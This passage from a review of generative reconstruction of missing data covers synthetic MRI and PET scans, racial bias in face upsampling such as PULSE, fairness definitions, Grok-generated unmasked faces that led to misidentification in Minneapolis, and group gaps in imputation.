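The fullest recent test, *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation* (Gkotsis, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), uses that collection. The researchers compared three ways of generating a patient's contrast scan from their T1, T2 and FLAIR scans. The first, CoNeS, is a neural field, a network that uses each point's position as well as the observed scans. The second is a diffusion model, and the third is a diffusion model that also receives the CoNeS image as input. The researchers divided the 335 patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four.

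The combined generator had the best image scores. On a slice through the tumour, its PSNR was 27.3 dB and its SSIM 0.957, compared with 24.3 dB and 0.949 for CoNeS and 25.1 dB and 0.955 for the diffusion model. Its mean absolute error was 6.8% on that slice but 17.7% inside the enhancing tumour, the region doctors use contrast to show.

Gkotsis and colleagues then used the images to outline the tumour with a segmentation program and to separate high-grade from low-grade cases with two kinds of classifier. One kind used 18 measured features of the outlined tumour, such as its size and texture, and the other was a neural network that received the whole brain volume. The table shows the average results when these programs received the three ordinary scans plus the image in the first column.

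| Contrast image | Dice, whole tumour | Dice, tumour core | Dice, enhancing tumour | AUC, measured features | AUC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.656 | 0.434 | 0.826 | 0.776 |
| Real | 0.878 | 0.822 | 0.745 | 0.884 | 0.822 |
| CoNeS | 0.871 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.865 | 0.816 |
| Diffusion | 0.874 | 0.707 | 0.487 | 0.860 | 0.824 |
| Combined | 0.876 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.873 | 0.807 |

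The contrast scan hardly matters for the whole tumour, because swelling and infiltration are visible without it. On enhancing tumour, the combined generator scored 0.739, close to the 0.745 for real contrast. The difference was still statistically significant in a patient-by-patient comparison, which can detect a consistent shortfall that is hard to see in the averages. On the tumour core, the generator closed less than half of the gap between no contrast and real contrast.

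The rise from 0.434 to 0.739 is striking because the generator received only the three scans that the segmentation program already had, so it could not add information about the patient. Presumably it had learned from other patients' contrast scans how to bring out signs that the segmentation program, trained on outlines alone, had missed. The result varied more across the five groups than it did with real contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.067 against 0.022, and nobody has yet repeated it on patients from another collection.

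The design also favours the synthetic images. The team trained a new segmentation program for each kind of input, so the program tested on synthetic scans had also been trained on them and could adapt to their faults. A hospital that replaced a missing scan so it could use existing software would be giving a synthetic scan to a program trained on real ones, which the study did not test.

For grading, none of the AUC differences between synthetic and real contrast was statistically significant, but 76 low-grade cases are too few to rule out a modest difference. At the chosen threshold, the classifier based on measured features recognised 60% of low-grade tumours with real contrast, 47% with the combined generator's images and 31% without contrast.

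Individual scans show errors that these averages hide. The diffusion model drew a bright ring, a feature strongly associated with high-grade disease, around one low-grade tumour. A training set dominated by high-grade tumours would make this kind of error more likely, though a single case can't establish the cause. In a high-grade patient, CoNeS and the combined generator left out a real ring. All three generators almost entirely missed a small lesion at the back of another patient's brain. They also missed a small enhancing area beside the site of an earlier operation, which suggested that the tumour had come back. Gkotsis and colleagues call it the most important finding in that scan because the patient's treatment would depend on it. Medical physicists chose these examples without a blinded reading by radiologists, and the study does not report how often such errors occurred.

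Gkotsis and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images keep much of the information needed for grading but cannot replace real contrast scans in the clinic. All of them work for GE HealthCare, most in its Pharmaceutical Diagnostics division. The company sells gadolinium contrast agents, so this conclusion suits its business, but the collection is public and other groups can repeat the work. The reported numbers are also more favourable to synthetic contrast than a reader might expect from the conclusion.

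### False findings in breast MRI and PET

In *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI*, Osuala, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used a GAN to generate contrast-enhanced scans from only a single T1-weighted scan taken before the injection. They published images of six patients, four chosen by hand and two at random. In one of the hand-picked cases, the synthetic scan has bright regions that the real contrast scan lacks. Both random cases have errors. In one, only part of the tumour lights up in the synthetic scan. In the other, the synthetic scan omits dark areas inside the tumour that suggest dead tissue in the real scan. The team explains that this dead core was not clearly visible before contrast.

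All 922 patients in the dataset had invasive breast cancer, so the study can't show how often the generator would add false enhancement to scans of healthy breasts. The team nevertheless suggests using synthetic contrast in high-risk screening, where most women don't have cancer. If the 2018 experiment is a guide, training only on cancer patients should encourage false additions. The training images did include slices without a tumour, which may limit the effect.

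In the same study, synthetic contrast scans were useful as training data. A segmentation program trained only on scans without contrast reached a Dice score of 0.484 on real contrast scans. One trained on synthetic contrast scans reached 0.687, and one trained on real contrast scans reached 0.790. Adding synthetic scans to the real contrast scans raised the score only from 0.790 to 0.797. When the test scans had no contrast, adding synthetic contrast scans to training scans without contrast lowered the score from 0.569 to 0.531. None of these tests measured how well the program outlined tumours on synthetic scans, which is what a patient who can't receive contrast would need. Osuala and colleagues acknowledge the false tumours but think the method could still flag suspicious areas for a doctor to check.

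False content in a synthesised PET image can hide a disease as well as imitate one. Xia and colleagues point to a PET image, generated from an MRI scan, that shows falsely high glucose uptake in the temporoparietal region, towards the side and back of the brain. They warn that this could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's typically lowers uptake in this region, so the error is more likely to make a sick patient look healthy than the reverse. The same paper introduces PASTA, a diffusion model that takes demographic data, cognitive test scores and Alzheimer's biomarkers as input along with the MRI scan. PASTA preserved signs of disease better than a baseline model without the additional data, as one would expect if these data narrow the range of PET images consistent with the MRI scan.

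### Evidence that synthetic scans keep diagnostic content

Radiologists may be unable to spot a synthetic scan by eye. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a model based on CycleGAN to turn T2 scans of pituitary tumours into diffusion images, which reflect how freely water moves through tissue. Two neuroradiologists each judged 75 real and 75 synthetic images. They labelled only 19.3% of the synthetic images as synthetic, along with 16.7% of the real ones. Their overall accuracy was 49% and 52%, about what guessing would give.

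The 19.3% figure shows that the images were realistic, and that a doctor could not count on noticing a false detail by its appearance. It does not show even slight skill, because the readers called nearly everything real, and it is not evidence that the images were wrong.

A more useful test was using the images to predict whether a tumour was soft or fibrous, which affects how surgeons remove it. In 51 test patients, the AUC was 0.61 from the T2 scan alone, 0.84 from three synthetic diffusion images and 0.86 from the real ones. In 69 patients from other hospitals, it was 0.59 from T2 and 0.81 from the synthetic images, with no real diffusion images for comparison. As with the glioma segmentation, the synthetic images can only have made information in the T2 scan easier for the classifier to use. The confidence intervals are wide (0.73 to 0.96 for the synthetic images in the first group),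 but the improvement at the other hospitals makes a chance result less likely.

*Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whole radiology reports. Its generator, PMM-Synth, can produce any of six MRI sequences from whichever ones are available. For each of 20 glioma patients, two radiologists read four sets of six sequences in random order, with time between readings, and did not know which images were synthetic. One set was entirely real. The others contained three, two or one real sequences, and PMM-Synth generated the rest.

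The radiologists' overall impressions from the incomplete sets mostly matched those they had formed from the real scans. The team compared each radiologist's two sets of diagnoses using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and extra diagnoses and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The first radiologist scored 0.89 with three real sequences and 0.86 with one, and the second scored 0.95 and 0.96. The detailed findings changed more for the first radiologist, whose similarity score fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

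In one patient, the first radiologist saw small patches of marked enhancement on the real scans and suspected a grade III tumour. When only the T1 scan was real, the same radiologist saw no definite enhancement, measured the tumour as 36 by 19 mm instead of 49 by 22 mm, and reported a low-grade glioma. The second radiologist had called this tumour low-grade even on the real scans, so radiologists can disagree without synthetic images. Each radiologist read the real set only once, so the study can't separate the effect of synthesis from ordinary variation between two readings. High agreement is also easier to reach when half of the sequences are real, because much of a report describes what the real ones show.

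Synthetic scans can also help when they don't replace the patient's own. Zotova and colleagues looked for subtle brain lesions that cause epilepsy, using a detector trained on healthy brains to flag anything that differs from them. PET scans of healthy people are scarce because they involve radiation, so the team generated some from healthy people's MRI scans. All 17 patients in the test had real MRI and PET scans. A detector trained on 35 healthy people with real PET found 8 of the 19 lesions, while one trained on 35 healthy people with synthetic PET found 14.

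Surprisingly, the synthetic data beat the real data. Zotova and colleagues suggest that the synthetic scans vary less from person to person than real ones, which narrows the range that the detector accepts as normal and makes it more sensitive. Too little variety is a defect in most uses of a generator but may have helped here, though a narrower range could also lead the detector to flag harmless differences. The two training groups consisted of different people, which may account for part of the gap. The scoring was generous, since a lesion counted as found if any of the detector's ten most suspicious regions touched it. The team urges caution about its explanation and calls for a larger trial.

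They also describe earlier work that makes use of the erasure of disease. In that method, a generator trained only on healthy people produces a "healthy" PET scan from an epilepsy patient's MRI, and the researchers subtract the patient's real PET scan from it. A region where the real uptake is lower than the synthetic may be the source of the seizures. The method relies on the same tendency that removed tumours in the 2018 experiment, but here it does no harm because the real scan is available for comparison.

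### Which missing scans are recoverable

Synthesis works best when the observed scans respond to the same tissue property as the missing scan. Wu, Yao and colleagues suggest that T2 and diffusion images both reflect the amount of fibrous tissue in a pituitary tumour, which would explain why one can substitute for the other when judging how firm the tumour is. The outline of a whole glioma is an even easier case, since the ordinary sequences already show it.

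Contrast enhancement is hard to synthesise because it depends on damage to the blood-brain barrier, which the other sequences do not measure. They record water content and tissue structure, which often change in tumours with barrier damage, so a network can predict fairly well whether a tumour enhances at all, as Ruffle and colleagues found. The exact pattern is less certain, because two tumours that look alike before contrast is injected can differ afterwards in whether they have a complete ring, a partial one or a single bright spot.

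Further measurements of a patient might show where that patient's barrier is leaking, which training on more patients can't do. Gkotsis and colleagues propose adding diffusion scans and susceptibility-weighted scans, which are sensitive to blood products, to the input.

How much can be recovered also depends on the clinical question. A synthetic contrast scan may be good enough to measure a whole tumour but fail to show whether the tumour has returned after surgery. Swelling around the operation site can look much the same on FLAIR whether or not it has, and a recurrence may begin as an enhancing spot of a few millimetres. An error that small hardly affects the generator's training loss or average score.

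## Reconstructions that put a person in the wrong demographic group

A generator that fills in part of a face from its prior can change the person's apparent race, sex or age, much as a generator of scans can replace a tumour with healthy tissue. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, use the term "representation error" for a reconstruction that shows a member of one group as a member of another. The best-known example comes from a program that sharpened pixelated photographs. Its inputs, like those in nearly all the experiments described here, were degraded rather than absent, but the reasoning also applies to absent modalities, as do the earlier results on realism.

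### The PULSE case

In June 2020 a Twitter user ran a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama through PULSE, a program from Duke University, and got a sharp picture of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported that PULSE also made the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white. According to VentureBeat, when other users tried it, PULSE gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and turned Muhammad Ali into a white man.

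Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, wanted to avoid the blur that comes from averaging over many possible faces. They used StyleGAN, a GAN from Nvidia that turns a list of random numbers, z, into a realistic face. PULSE leaves this generator G unchanged and searches for a z that satisfies

‖DS(G(z)) − I_LR‖ ≤ ε

where I_LR is the pixelated input, DS is the operation that shrinks a picture to the same size, and ε is a small tolerance. The search starts from a random z and takes 100 steps, each meant to bring the shrunken face closer to the input. It also keeps z within the range that StyleGAN normally uses, so that the result still looks like a face.

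At its strongest setting, PULSE turns a picture of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, which is 4,096 output pixels for every input pixel. A huge number of faces fit the same input. A pale face in dim light and a darker face in bright light can shrink to much the same pixels, so a white man can satisfy the formula as well as Obama does. (Menon and colleagues later noted that their first public code returned a face even when the search had failed to find a match.)

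Researchers argued publicly about the cause. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, objected that data are not the only source of bias. LeCun replied that he had meant this particular case, in which the bias "clearly comes from the data", as Andrey Kurenkov recounted in The Gradient. The artist Mario Klingemann instead blamed PULSE's search method. He used the same StyleGAN model on the same pixelated photo of Obama, started the search from different random points, and obtained more faces that did not look white. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that failing to test the program on people of colour was itself negligent.

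Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations. Neither changing the range of z nor using many random restarts made an apparent difference. The restart result is hard to reconcile with Klingemann's pictures, although he warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples. They also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups, using 100 photographs per group and five attempts at each. PULSE found a matching face for 79% of Black people, 83% of white people and 90% of Latino people. These figures show only whether it found a match, not whether the face appeared to be of the right race.

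PULSE's developers concluded that the bias most likely came from StyleGAN, the generator it uses, and cited an analysis by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% Black. Yann LeCun seems to have been right that the training data caused the bias in this case, but the developers did not test a different search method on the same generator.

### How the majority takes over

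Jalal and colleagues explain with a simple calculation why both sides had a point. Suppose that 80% of the pictures in a collection show dogs and 20% show cats, and that the pixelated input y is never more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a dog is then at least

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.8 / 1.2 = 2/3

In a dataset of 80% dogs and 20% cats, even the most cat-like input may still probably have come from a dog. An algorithm that maximizes how often it gets the species right will then always draw a dog. It will be right 80% of the time but wrong about every cat, and it will amplify the 80 to 20 imbalance in the data to 100 to 0 in its output.

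If a group makes up a share q of the prior, it becomes the most probable answer only when the evidence favours it by more than (1 − q)/q to 1. This threshold is 4 to 1 for the cats and 19 to 1 for a group that makes up 5%. With the StyleGAN shares above, "Black" becomes more probable than "white" only if a Black face is more than seven times as likely as a white one to produce the pixelated input.

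The argument is stronger when less is observed. As the input becomes less informative, the evidence ratio approaches 1 to 1 and the posterior approaches the prior, so fewer members of small groups reach the threshold. If a modality is missing and the others are unrelated to the person's group, nobody in a minority reaches it. But the amount of evidence matters more than the type of input. A medical record that states a patient's sex is better evidence of it than a blurred photograph, if the generator uses the record.

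Jalal and colleagues tested this on pictures of cats and dogs. They trained StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, on three mixtures of the two species. They then used each generator with both PULSE and posterior sampling, and used a classifier to count how often the reconstruction showed the wrong species. For the two unequal mixtures, the test pictures had the same proportions as the training pictures. The table shows the results for inputs of 8 by 8 pixels.

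| Cats in training data | PULSE: cats turned into dogs | PULSE: dogs turned into cats | Sampling: cats turned into dogs | Sampling: dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |
| 50% | 160 of 500 (32%) | 179 of 500 (36%) | 119 of 500 (24%) | 146 of 500 (29%) |
| 80% | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) |

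Comparing the rows shows the effect of the data. The pattern reverses when cats are the majority and nearly disappears when the numbers are equal. Each row uses one generator, so comparing the columns within a row shows the effect of the algorithm. With 20% cats in the test set, only 34 of PULSE's 625 outputs (5%) were cats, compared with 114 (18%) for posterior sampling. PULSE therefore exaggerated the imbalance in its data, and LeCun's explanation was incomplete.

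PULSE gained very little accuracy in exchange. It made 111 errors in the first row, while a program that ignored the input and always drew a dog would have made 125. Posterior sampling made 129, but it gave cats some chance of being reconstructed as cats.

Balancing the training data helped the minority more than changing the algorithm did. "Balanced" here means equal numbers from each group, rather than numbers that match the population. The Verge gives the example of the United Kingdom, where a representative set of faces would be mostly white.

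### Four conditions for fair representation

Since some representation errors are unavoidable with a poor input, Jalal and colleagues ask how a fair algorithm should distribute them. They write x* for the true image, x̂ for the reconstruction, y for the input and c_i for group i, and define four conditions:

- Representation demographic parity requires Pr(x̂ ∈ c_i | x* ∈ c_i) to be the same for every group. Women, for example, must come out as women as often as men come out as men.
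- Proportional representation requires Pr(x̂ ∈ c_i) = Pr(x* ∈ c_i) for every group, so that the outputs as a whole have the same make-up as the people who went in.
- Conditional proportional representation requires Pr(x̂ ∈ c_i | y) = Pr(x* ∈ c_i | y) for every group and every input. If 30% of the people who could have produced a particular blurred picture are Black, 30% of its reconstructions must be too.
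- Symmetric pairwise error requires Pr(x̂ ∈ c_i, x* ∈ c_j) = Pr(x̂ ∈ c_j, x* ∈ c_i) for every pair of groups. As many Black people must come out white as white people come out Black.

The conditional version implies symmetric pairwise error, because the true image and the reconstruction are then independent draws from the same distribution and so are interchangeable. If the groups don't overlap and together include everyone, symmetric pairwise error implies proportional representation, since each group gains as many members as it loses.

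Parity conflicts with the other three. If one group is more than half the population and can't always be distinguished from the rest by the input, no algorithm can satisfy both parity and proportional representation. Suppose 10 of 80 dogs become cats and 10 of 20 cats become dogs. The totals stay the same, but 87.5% of dogs are reconstructed correctly and only 50% of cats. When equal numbers are swapped, the smaller group always loses a larger share of its members.

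The next table compares four rules on 80 dogs and 20 cats. It assumes that every input looks either cat-like or dog-like, and that cats and dogs each look like their own species two-thirds of the time, so the evidence is never stronger than 2 to 1.

| Rule | Dogs shown as dogs | Cats shown as cats | Cats among 100 outputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the most probable species | 100% | 0% | 0 | 20 |
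| Posterior sampling | 81% | 26% | 20 | 30 |
| Posterior sampling with a 50:50 prior | 56% | 56% | 47 | 44 |
| Draw whichever species the input resembles | 67% | 67% | 40 | 33 |

The first rule makes the fewest errors but satisfies none of the conditions. Ordinary posterior sampling satisfies all of them except parity. The third rule is how Jalal and colleagues achieve parity. They prove that some reweighting of the groups always achieves it, and for two groups the correct weights are equal. The fourth rule also achieves parity here, with fewer errors, but its outputs still contain twice as many cats as the population does.

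Posterior sampling has another advantage when people can't agree on the groups. For conditional proportional representation to hold for every possible set of images, the output for each input must fall into every set exactly as often as the true image would. Two distributions that agree on every set are the same, so the output must follow the posterior. Posterior sampling is therefore the only method that satisfies the condition for all groupings, and it needs no list of groups. Jalal and colleagues call this property obliviousness. They value it because racial categories vary between places and purposes, and because whoever draws up the list has power over the people it classifies. If the groups are fixed in advance, other methods can also satisfy the condition.

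Parity means that people in every group are equally likely to be shown as members of their own group, so it depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose an algorithm shows 80% of white people as white, 80% of South Asians as South Asian and 80% of East Asians as East Asian, which is parity for three groups. Suppose it also shows 10% of each Asian group as the other. If the two Asian groups are combined, those 10% count as correct, so the rate for Asians rises to 90% while the rate for white people stays at 80%, and parity fails even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Parity can hold for both groupings only if the algorithm never confuses South Asians with East Asians, and for all possible groupings only if every reconstruction is perfect.

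The guarantee for posterior sampling fails if the generator's prior doesn't match the people who use the system. If a generator whose faces are 73% white is used in a city where few people are white, exact sampling from its posterior will still reconstruct many residents as white. Jalal and colleagues avoided this problem by using test sets that matched the generator's prior.

They also acknowledge that symmetry equalizes the number of errors between two groups, not the rate, so the smaller group always has the higher error rate. This showed when they applied posterior sampling to 500 faces shrunk 32-fold. A classifier judged that 282 of 301 adults without glasses stayed in that group after reconstruction, but only 5 of 10 children with glasses did. For race, they published example pictures but no counts. In those pictures, posterior sampling preserved people's features better than PULSE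 did, but the two methods used different generators, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the search method.

### Is the right group enough?

Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, object that these conditions treat every reconstruction as either entirely right or wrong. An algorithm that returns blank images for one group scores the same as one whose images narrowly miss the group. The conditions also ignore variety within a group. An algorithm could satisfy parity perfectly even if it turned every blurred photo of a woman into the same picture of one woman and gave everyone else varied, accurate reconstructions.

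They propose comparing whole distributions. For a group a, the Group Perceptual Index is

GPI(a) = d( p(X | A = a), p(X̂ | A = a) )

where X is the true image, X̂ the reconstruction, A the person's group and d a measure of the distance between two distributions. A score of zero means that the group's reconstructions, taken together, are distributed exactly like its real pictures. An algorithm has perfect perceptual fairness if all groups have the same score. The single repeated woman would give women a poor score and expose the problem.

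Posterior sampling can fail this test badly. If the input contains no information about species, 80% of the reconstructions of cats will be dogs and 20% of the reconstructions of dogs will be cats. The scores are then 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for dogs when the distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. Ohayon and colleagues prove more generally that the scores can't all be equal under this distance if the algorithm's outputs as a whole are distributed like real images, one group is a majority, and at least one group has a score above zero.

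In their main experiment, they used an image-editing model to make four versions of each face in a standard test set: young and Asian, young and non-Asian, old and Asian, and old and non-Asian. They shrank the pictures and restored them with up to 11 programs, most of them much newer than PULSE. The young non-Asian faces did best on both measures, as expected from training sets made up mainly of young white people. The two old groups had similar rates on the parity measure, both close to zero at a 32-fold reduction, but in most tests the new index was worse for old Asians than for old non-Asians.

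A separate check of ethnicity alone confirmed that the programs preserved it better in the old non-Asian faces. The parity measure did not show this difference because it scored age and ethnicity together. A reconstruction that makes an old person look young counts as wrong whether or not it also changes the person's ethnicity.

Ohayon and colleagues warn that the synthetic faces in this experiment may contain stereotypes. One instruction to the editing model asked for a "120 years old human". The index also worked well only with image features from a classifier trained to recognise age and ethnicity, so someone still has to decide which attributes matter. Groups can also have equal scores when their reconstructions are equally bad.

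Like FID, the index describes sets of images, not individual images. Ohayon and colleagues note that an algorithm can get a perfect score for one group by ignoring the input and returning a random member of that group.

### Faces from a voice or a DNA sample

When a generator produces a face from a voice recording or a DNA sample, the face is a completely missing modality because the system has observed none of its pixels. The closest test in this literature is by Jalal and colleagues, who reduced cat and dog pictures to one pixel each, leaving almost no information about species. With 125 cats, 500 dogs and a generator trained on the same mixture, random guessing at the base rates would assign the wrong species to about 100 of each. Posterior sampling got 102 cats and 106 dogs wrong, while PULSE got 113 cats and 58 dogs wrong. When cats were the majority, PULSE turned all 125 dogs into cats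 and no cats into dogs.

A voice or a genome contains much more information than that pixel, but the amount varies by attribute. A DNA sequence usually shows a person's chromosomal sex and is informative about ancestry, but it reveals little about age and nothing about hairstyle or scars. A voice often indicates sex and rough age but contains no direct information about skin colour. A generator would have to infer skin colour from language and accent, and would tend to be wrong about people whose accent is unusual for their group.

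Suppose 10% of the speakers in the training data belong to some group, and a speaker has an accent that is twice as common inside the group as outside it. The probability that this speaker belongs to the group is

(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.2 / 1.1 ≈ 18%

A generator that returns the most probable face will never show such a speaker as a member of the group. A posterior sampler will do so in 18% of its draws, which satisfies conditional proportional representation exactly but still depicts 82% of the group's members who speak this way as belonging to the wrong group.

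Jalal and colleagues point out that dissatisfied users of a randomised method can rerun it until the result represents them. This works for people restoring their own photographs, but a detective with a recording of an unknown caller cannot know which result to keep.

DNA is strong evidence of ancestry, so all four conditions could nearly hold for broad ancestry groups. Most of the facial detail would still come from the prior, so the picture might show a typical member of the right group and resemble many innocent people in it.

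### A false face in Minneapolis

A reconstruction can do harm without changing a person's apparent demographic group. On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in her car in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the bystander videos. Users of the social network X uploaded frames from a video and asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how Grok filled in the hidden part of the face.

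The pictures spread quickly. Some versions showed the man smiling, and one Facebook post asked readers to help identify him and call the Minneapolis police. The name "Steve Grove" soon began circulating with the pictures. Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent Who Shot* (2026) describes a post that combined an AI-altered image with this name and urged people to contact the county's prosecutor and demand charges.

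At least two men named Steve or Steven Grove were targets of the anger. One, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota and did not work for ICE. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it believed it was facing a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). The *Star Tribune*, NPR and other news organisations identified the ICE agent as Jonathan Ross.

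The false name may not have come from the AI image, and neither Lead Stories nor NPR could establish its source. Tuquero writes that the shop owner resembles the man in the pictures, which could have drawn suspicion to him or made an existing rumour more convincing. The owner pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair. The image did give people a face to compare with his, which the real video did not.

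The request to Grok was partly a missing-data problem, because the videos showed the agent's build, clothing and the uncovered part of his face, but nothing under the mask. Any realistic mouth and jaw would have fitted the footage, so the smiling and unsmiling versions were equally unfounded. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that an enhanced face may look clear but be "devoid of reality" for the purpose of identifying someone.

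An earlier case shows that a fabricated face can also make people reject a correct identification. In September 2025, X users asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's photographs of the suspect in the shooting of the political activist Charlie Kirk. PolitiFact found that Grok had produced images of a different person, changed the design on the suspect's shirt and distorted his sunglasses. A Utah sheriff's office shared one of the images. The German broadcaster DW reported that many people compared the AI image with the arrested man's mugshot, noticed that the ears and mouth did not match, and claimed that he was not the man in the surveillance footage.

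## Reconstruction error that differs between groups

A generative model can get a person's demographic group right and still reconstruct that person's data less accurately than data from people in other groups. For example, its errors may be slightly larger for older patients without any single scan looking wrong. Detecting this difference, known as a group gap, requires comparing reconstructions with real data separately for each group. A group gap can also arise in the downstream model, if the reconstructions make its predictions less accurate for one group.

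Most theory about how reconstruction error differs between groups concerns tables of numbers, such as laboratory results, where the methods for filling in missing values are simple enough to analyse exactly. Few studies have measured these differences in generated scans.

### Why some groups have more missing data

*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes three mechanisms that leave some patient groups with more missing data than others.

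Limited access to care is one reason some groups have less complete medical records. Insurance, education and distance to a hospital affect how often people see a doctor and whether they get advanced tests, so poorer or more remote patients have less data on record. Family histories, for example, are more often incomplete for Black patients.

Medical guidelines can have the same effect when they are based on research into only part of the population. Researchers long studied heart disease mainly in men. Women with heart failure are more likely to feel tired, while men more often report chest pain. A rule that reserves heart scans for patients with "standard" symptoms will therefore leave more women without a scan.

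The remaining mechanism is confirmation bias, in which doctors order or record a test only when they expect it to show something. British general practitioners, for example, are more likely to record the weight of patients who are underweight or overweight. If the distribution of weight differs between social groups, the pattern of missing weights also differs, even if every doctor treats the groups alike.

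The first two mechanisms produce data that are missing at random in the statistical sense, if the record includes the patient's group and symptoms. Confirmation bias produces data missing not at random, which is worse for a generator because it learns from patients whose doctors expected a scan to be informative, then fills in scans for patients whose doctors did not.

The pattern also occurs outside medicine. *Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2022) examined a long-running survey of American high-school students and their parents. The parents of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students left 6–7% more values missing than the parents of white and Asian students. The difference was 15% on questions about a second caregiver, because more students in the first group live with a single parent.

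Developers often overlook these patterns. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of machine-learning papers on clinical problems. In that review, 65% of the papers mentioned missing data, fewer than 10% stated their assumptions about it, and 24% checked whether how they handled it affected their conclusions.

### Three sources of a group gap

Jeong and colleagues worked out exactly how large the group gap is in the simplest possible case. One value is missing, nothing else is known about the person, and the values are missing completely at random within each of two groups. With no other information, a filling method can only insert the same number for everyone. The ideal number is the one with the smallest average squared error over the missing cases. The gap between the two groups' errors is then

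|L₀ − L₁| = |(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)² + (V₀ − V₁)|

where L is a group's mean squared error, p its share of the missing cases, m its mean and V its variance. The gap therefore depends on the mix of missing cases, the difference in group means and the difference in variances.

The ideal number is the mean of the missing cases, p₀m₀ + p₁m₁. It is p₁(m₁ − m₀) away from group 0's mean and p₀(m₁ − m₀) away from group 1's. Each group's error is the square of this distance plus the group's variance. Subtracting one error from the other gives the formula, because p₀ + p₁ = 1.

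Suppose a hospital has 1,000 majority patients with a mean of 10 on some blood test and 250 minority patients with a mean of 14. The variance is 4 in both groups. The value is missing for 100 majority patients (10%) and 150 minority patients (60%). The table shows the results of four ways of filling in the missing values.

| Value filled in | Squared error, majority | Squared error, minority | Average over the 250 missing cases |
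|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the observed values (10.4) | 4.16 | 16.96 | 11.84 |
| True mean of the missing cases (12.4) | 9.76 | 6.56 | 7.84 |
| Mean of the patient's own group (10 or 14) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| A random observed value | 9.60 | 22.40 | 17.28 |

The theorem describes the second row. The minority makes up 60% of the missing cases and the means differ by 4, so the gap is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, and the majority has the larger error. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires the mean of the unrecorded values.

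Real methods resemble the first row because they learn from observed data. The observed values come from 900 majority patients and only 100 minority patients, so their mean is close to the majority's. The formula for the gap is the same, except that it uses the groups' shares of the observed cases instead of the missing ones. The gap becomes (0.9 − 0.1) × 16 = 12.8, and the minority now has the larger error.

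Most of this gap would exist even if both groups were missing data at the same rate. If 10% of each group lacked the value, the minority would make up 20% of the observed cases, and the gap would still be 9.6. The minority's higher missing rate adds only 3.2 to the gap, but it raises the number of minority patients with a filled-in value from 25 to 150.

These errors matter if someone acts on the result. Suppose doctors treat anything above 13 as abnormal, and values in each group follow a bell curve. About 69% of minority patients have values above 13, so filling in 10.4 hides an abnormal result for about 104 of the 150 minority patients with missing values. It does the same for about 7 of the 100 majority patients. These are omissions in the sense used earlier, and the method produces them without using any information about patients' groups.

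Filling in missing values with randomly chosen observed ones makes them look realistic, because they vary as real values do. But it adds the same amount of error to both groups, so reconstruction gets worse for everyone and the gap between the groups stays at 12.8.

### When the reconstruction method changes after training

A downstream model may treat groups equally in training and unequally in use if someone changes the reconstruction method in between. Jeong and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

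gap in use ≤ gap in training + K(r₀D₀ + r₁D₁)

Here K is the largest possible loss on a single case, and r is the proportion of a group that lacks the value. D is the total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between the two methods' joint distributions of filled-in data and outcomes for that group. Each group's D is multiplied by its r because only people with a missing value are affected.

In the blood-test example, r is 0.1 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority. K is 1 if the model's predictions are either right or wrong. If the new method shifts the filled-in data by a distance of 0.2 in both groups, a model with equal error rates in training could have error rates that differ by up to 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. Most of that comes from the minority, which has more values to fill in. This is an upper limit, so a change of method may leave the gap unchanged or shrink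 it, but Jeong and colleagues show that some cases reach the limit.

They expect mismatches to be common, because developers may not report how they filled in missing values. Privacy sometimes prevents disclosure, since even the average of a training set can leak information about the people in it.

A mismatch could arise when a hospital updates the generator but keeps the old downstream model, or when a downstream model trained on real scans receives synthetic ones. If one group lacks the scan more often, that group bears more of the risk.

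### No reconstruction method is fair for every later use

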